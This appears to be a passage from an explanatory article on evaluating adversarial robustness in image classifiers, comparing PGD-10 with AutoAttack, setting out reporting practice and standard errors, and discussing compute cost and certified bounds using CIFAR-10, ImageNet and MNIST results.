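| Ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
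| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The first attack's ten steps add up to at most ε, just enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. The steps of the usual PGD-10 at 8/255 can add up to 2.5ε, so the first attack is much weaker even though both are ten-step PGD.

AutoAttack would also have exposed this defence. Croce and Hein tested two networks that used it, at twice the budget, and measured robust accuracy of 1.02% and 0.00%.

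Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an adaptive attack designed by hand, because for any fixed attack someone can build a fragile network that resists it. Croce and Hein tested four of the same defences, and on two of them AutoAttack only partly succeeded where the adaptive attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images instead of classifying them.

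Croce and Hein argue the opposite, that the field needed a test that did not depend on the evaluator's skill, because even papers that tried to follow the guidelines published by Carlini and colleagues had produced poor evaluations. Both positions are reasonable, since a fixed test makes results comparable and catches careless evaluations, but an adaptive attack is needed when a design gives a particular reason to doubt the fixed test.

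RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every submitted network, invites outside researchers to try stronger attacks, and lists in a separate column the lowest accuracy anyone has found. New entries need a public paper and a copy of the trained network so that the organisers can repeat the test. They may temporarily list a network without a copy, but they mark its score as unverified.

Croce and colleagues keep the same three conditions in more recent documentation, whose rankings include papers from 2024. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The list also includes a network with a differential-equation layer, the design in the first row of the test-time table, so a listed network may still need further checks.

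*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that measures adversarial robustness only with AutoAttack, on 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. This is sensible for the conventional adversarially trained networks in its comparison, but testing an unusual design would require additional attacks.

### What a report should contain

A report should first give the attack settings, because "PGD-10" alone doesn't identify an attack. A usable description would be "ten steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255, untargeted cross-entropy, random start, five restarts", followed by the software version. For AutoAttack, the report should state whether the evaluation used the standard version, the version for random networks or a shortened one.

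PGD-10 is still useful for monitoring training, when a researcher may need a score after every epoch. Using it to choose the final checkpoint is risky because it may overrate some epochs more than others. It is safer to keep several promising checkpoints and compare their accuracy under a stronger attack, using images held out from training so that the test set plays no part in the choice.

A plot of accuracy against the number of PGD steps shows whether the search stopped too early. The number of steps should increase until accuracy levels off, for example from 10 to 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. Croce and Hein found that PGD can level off at a poor result whatever fixed step size it uses, so the plot should include at least two step sizes. Even after accuracy levels off, a different kind of attack can still lower it further, as the ImageNet results for group normalisation showed.

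A robustness report needs at least one targeted attack and one gradient-free attack. AutoAttack contains both. The report should give each attack's score beside the combined score, because differences between these scores help identify the problem.

The combined score should use each image's worst result across all attacks. Averaging over the attacks instead would raise a network's score whenever someone added a weak one.

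A comparison should test all networks on the same images, since some images are easier than others. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, a shortened AutoAttack on 50 CIFAR-10 images gives one network 52% robust accuracy, although its score on the full test set is 59.53%.

Repeated training runs show whether a difference comes from the method or from chance. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained each network three times when comparing types of normalisation, and found that batch normalisation was the most robust, especially on Tiny ImageNet. A report should list each run's score as well as the average, because individual scores can be far from the average. Two TRADES networks with identical settings scored 20.27% and 10.42% under AutoAttack, each about five percentage points from their average of 15.35%.

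For batch normalisation, the report should state which statistics and which set of layers were used, both for the attack and for the final classification. Dual BN scores 46.19% with its adversarial set and 0.10% with its clean set. The choice between fixed and batch statistics at test time can also make a large difference. In the CIFAR-10 results of Awais and colleagues, it changed accuracy under PGD by 23.5 points.

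### Warning signs in a results table

A reader can often spot a doubtful result without running any code.

| Sign | Example | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly normal clean accuracy beside high PGD-10 accuracy | Single BN at 16/255: 93.70% clean, 29.86% under PGD-10 | Robustness to large perturbations usually costs clean accuracy |
| A one-step attack beats PGD | The self-supervised defence that fell from 51.02% to 3.7% | Extra steps should help the attacker |
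| Accuracy well above chance at a huge budget | Nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 | Every image can be turned into the same grey square |
| AutoAttack appears weaker than PGD | 67.79% under AutoAttack, 64.64% under PGD-50 | AutoAttack may have returned unaltered images |
| Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy | 79.28% before and after FAB | The attack broke nothing |

The 40% figure comes from a defence that combines many binary classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

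Carlini and colleagues had already listed some of these signs in their guidelines, including one-step attacks that beat longer ones and black-box attacks that beat white-box ones.

High clean accuracy is best judged against the same architecture after ordinary training and after classical adversarial training. The leading RobustBench network is a poor reference for single BN at 16/255. It has almost the same clean accuracy and is very robust, but it is far larger and was tested at half the perturbation budget.

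A large gap between cross-entropy and DLR scores is another reason for caution. None of these signs proves that a score is wrong, and a network can be fragile without showing any of them.

### A poor report and a good one

A poor report of the comparison at 8/255 might read:

> Single BN and dual BN achieve similar robustness under PGD-10 (49.75% and 51.33%). Single BN has higher clean accuracy and is therefore preferable.

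Both numbers are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The report also leaves out the perturbation budget, the attack settings, the number of images and which layers use dual BN.

The number of test images determines the sampling error. For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the difference between two networks, a simple estimate is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. This gives, in percentage points:

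| Result | Value | Standard error, 1,000 images | Standard error, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BN, PGD-10 | 49.75% | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Dual BN, PGD-10 | 51.33% | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Difference, PGD-10 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| Single BN, AutoAttack | 7.03% | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Dual BN, AutoAttack | 46.19% | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Difference, AutoAttack | 39.16 | 1.77 | 0.56 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. With 1,000 images, the interval for the difference is about −2.8 to 6.0 points under PGD-10 and about 35.7 to 42.6 points under AutoAttack. With 10,000 images, the PGD-10 interval narrows to 0.2 to 3.0 points. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the difference under PGD-10, but that is still not the difference in robustness, because more images cannot correct for a weak attack.

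When both networks face the same images, the error is usually smaller than this simple estimate. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first network withstands and $c$ the number that only the second withstands. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the two networks disagreed on 2,000 of the 10,000 images under PGD-10, the standard error would be 0.45 points instead of 0.71. Published tables rarely give $b$ and $c$, but anyone who saves the result for each image can calculate them.

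A good report using the same published figures would read more like this:

We compared one single-BN and one dual-BN ResNet-18 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with ε = 8/255. For dual BN, we used the adversarial BN layers for both the attack and the classification. Clean accuracy was 88.06% for single BN and 82.77% for dual BN. Robust accuracy was 49.75% and 51.33% under PGD-10, but 7.03% and 46.19% under standard AutoAttack (standard errors 0.26 and 0.50 points), so PGD-10 greatly overestimated the robustness of single BN. We trained each network only once, so the standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

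A complete report would add the PGD-10 settings, the separate AutoAttack scores, a plot of accuracy against the number of PGD steps, and results from at least two more training runs. Even without them, a reader would know which network to prefer for robustness and how far to trust the evidence.

### Is a strong evaluation too expensive?

The main practical objection to AutoAttack is the amount of computation it needs. Melis and colleagues found that it used an average of nearly 6,700 forward and backward passes per image on a strong CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, a full test on 10,000 images takes about 67 million passes, compared with at most one million for PGD-10 with five restarts.

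Training also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each image, ten attack steps take 20 passes, and updating the network on the clean and adversarial versions takes another four, for a total of about 132 million passes. A full AutoAttack evaluation would take about half as much computation as training, and a test on 1,000 images about 5%. A fragile network takes less computation to evaluate, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it finds a change that makes the network misclassify it.

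A researcher comparing many designs can start with 1,000 images, which would be more than enough to reveal a 39-point gap. Only close results need the full test set. Differences of one or two points also need repeated training runs, which take more compute than AutoAttack. If compute is limited, it may be better to use it on those runs than on testing 9,000 more images.

The objection is stronger for test-time defences. If a defence makes classification 518 times slower, every attack step that runs through the full defence also becomes much slower. Croce, Gowal and colleagues reply that such a defence would be equally slow in use, which casts doubt on its practical value.

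### What certified bounds add

Unlike attacks, certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One such method calculates the range of values that each pixel can take, then the range of every feature in each layer. It certifies the image if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

These ranges become too wide because the calculation treats related quantities as if they varied independently. Suppose two features both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but subtracting one range from the other gives a range from −2 to 2. Such errors can build up over many layers until the method cannot prove that an image is robust even when it is.

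With a certified lower bound $L$ and an attack-based upper bound $U$ for each network, the true difference between networks A and B satisfies

$$L_A-U_B\;\le\;R_A-R_B\;\le\;U_A-L_B$$

If $L_A$ is greater than $U_B$, network A is certainly more robust on those test images, and no future attack can reverse the order.

On MNIST, the originally published attack results ranked the wrong network first among the nine that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 0.3. That network's published robust accuracy was 97.35%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 90.85%. Another network had a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack score of 93.96%. The other eight scored at most 92.83% under AutoAttack, so the certified network is provably the most robust of the nine.

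The same example shows that AutoAttack can give a warning even when its score is close to correct. On the certified network, accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack and 94.88% under the best gradient-based search, a gap that would almost certainly trigger the 0.2-point warning. But the certificate proves that the final score was at most 0.64 points too high.

For the CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, a certified bound above 7.03% for dual BN would prove that it is more robust than single BN. That threshold is well below dual BN's AutoAttack score of 46.19%, but the bound would have to reach 37.03% to prove an advantage of at least 30 points. Croce and colleagues point out that certified bounds tend to be especially loose for networks that were not trained for certification.

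Close rankings are even harder to prove with certified bounds. In the ImageNet experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, classical training scored 54.15% under the stronger attack and hybrid training with separate tokens scored 49.55%. To prove that the first network is more robust, its certified bound would have to exceed 49.55%, which is only 4.6 points below its attack score. Training both networks for certification might tighten the bounds, but it would also change the networks and could change their order.
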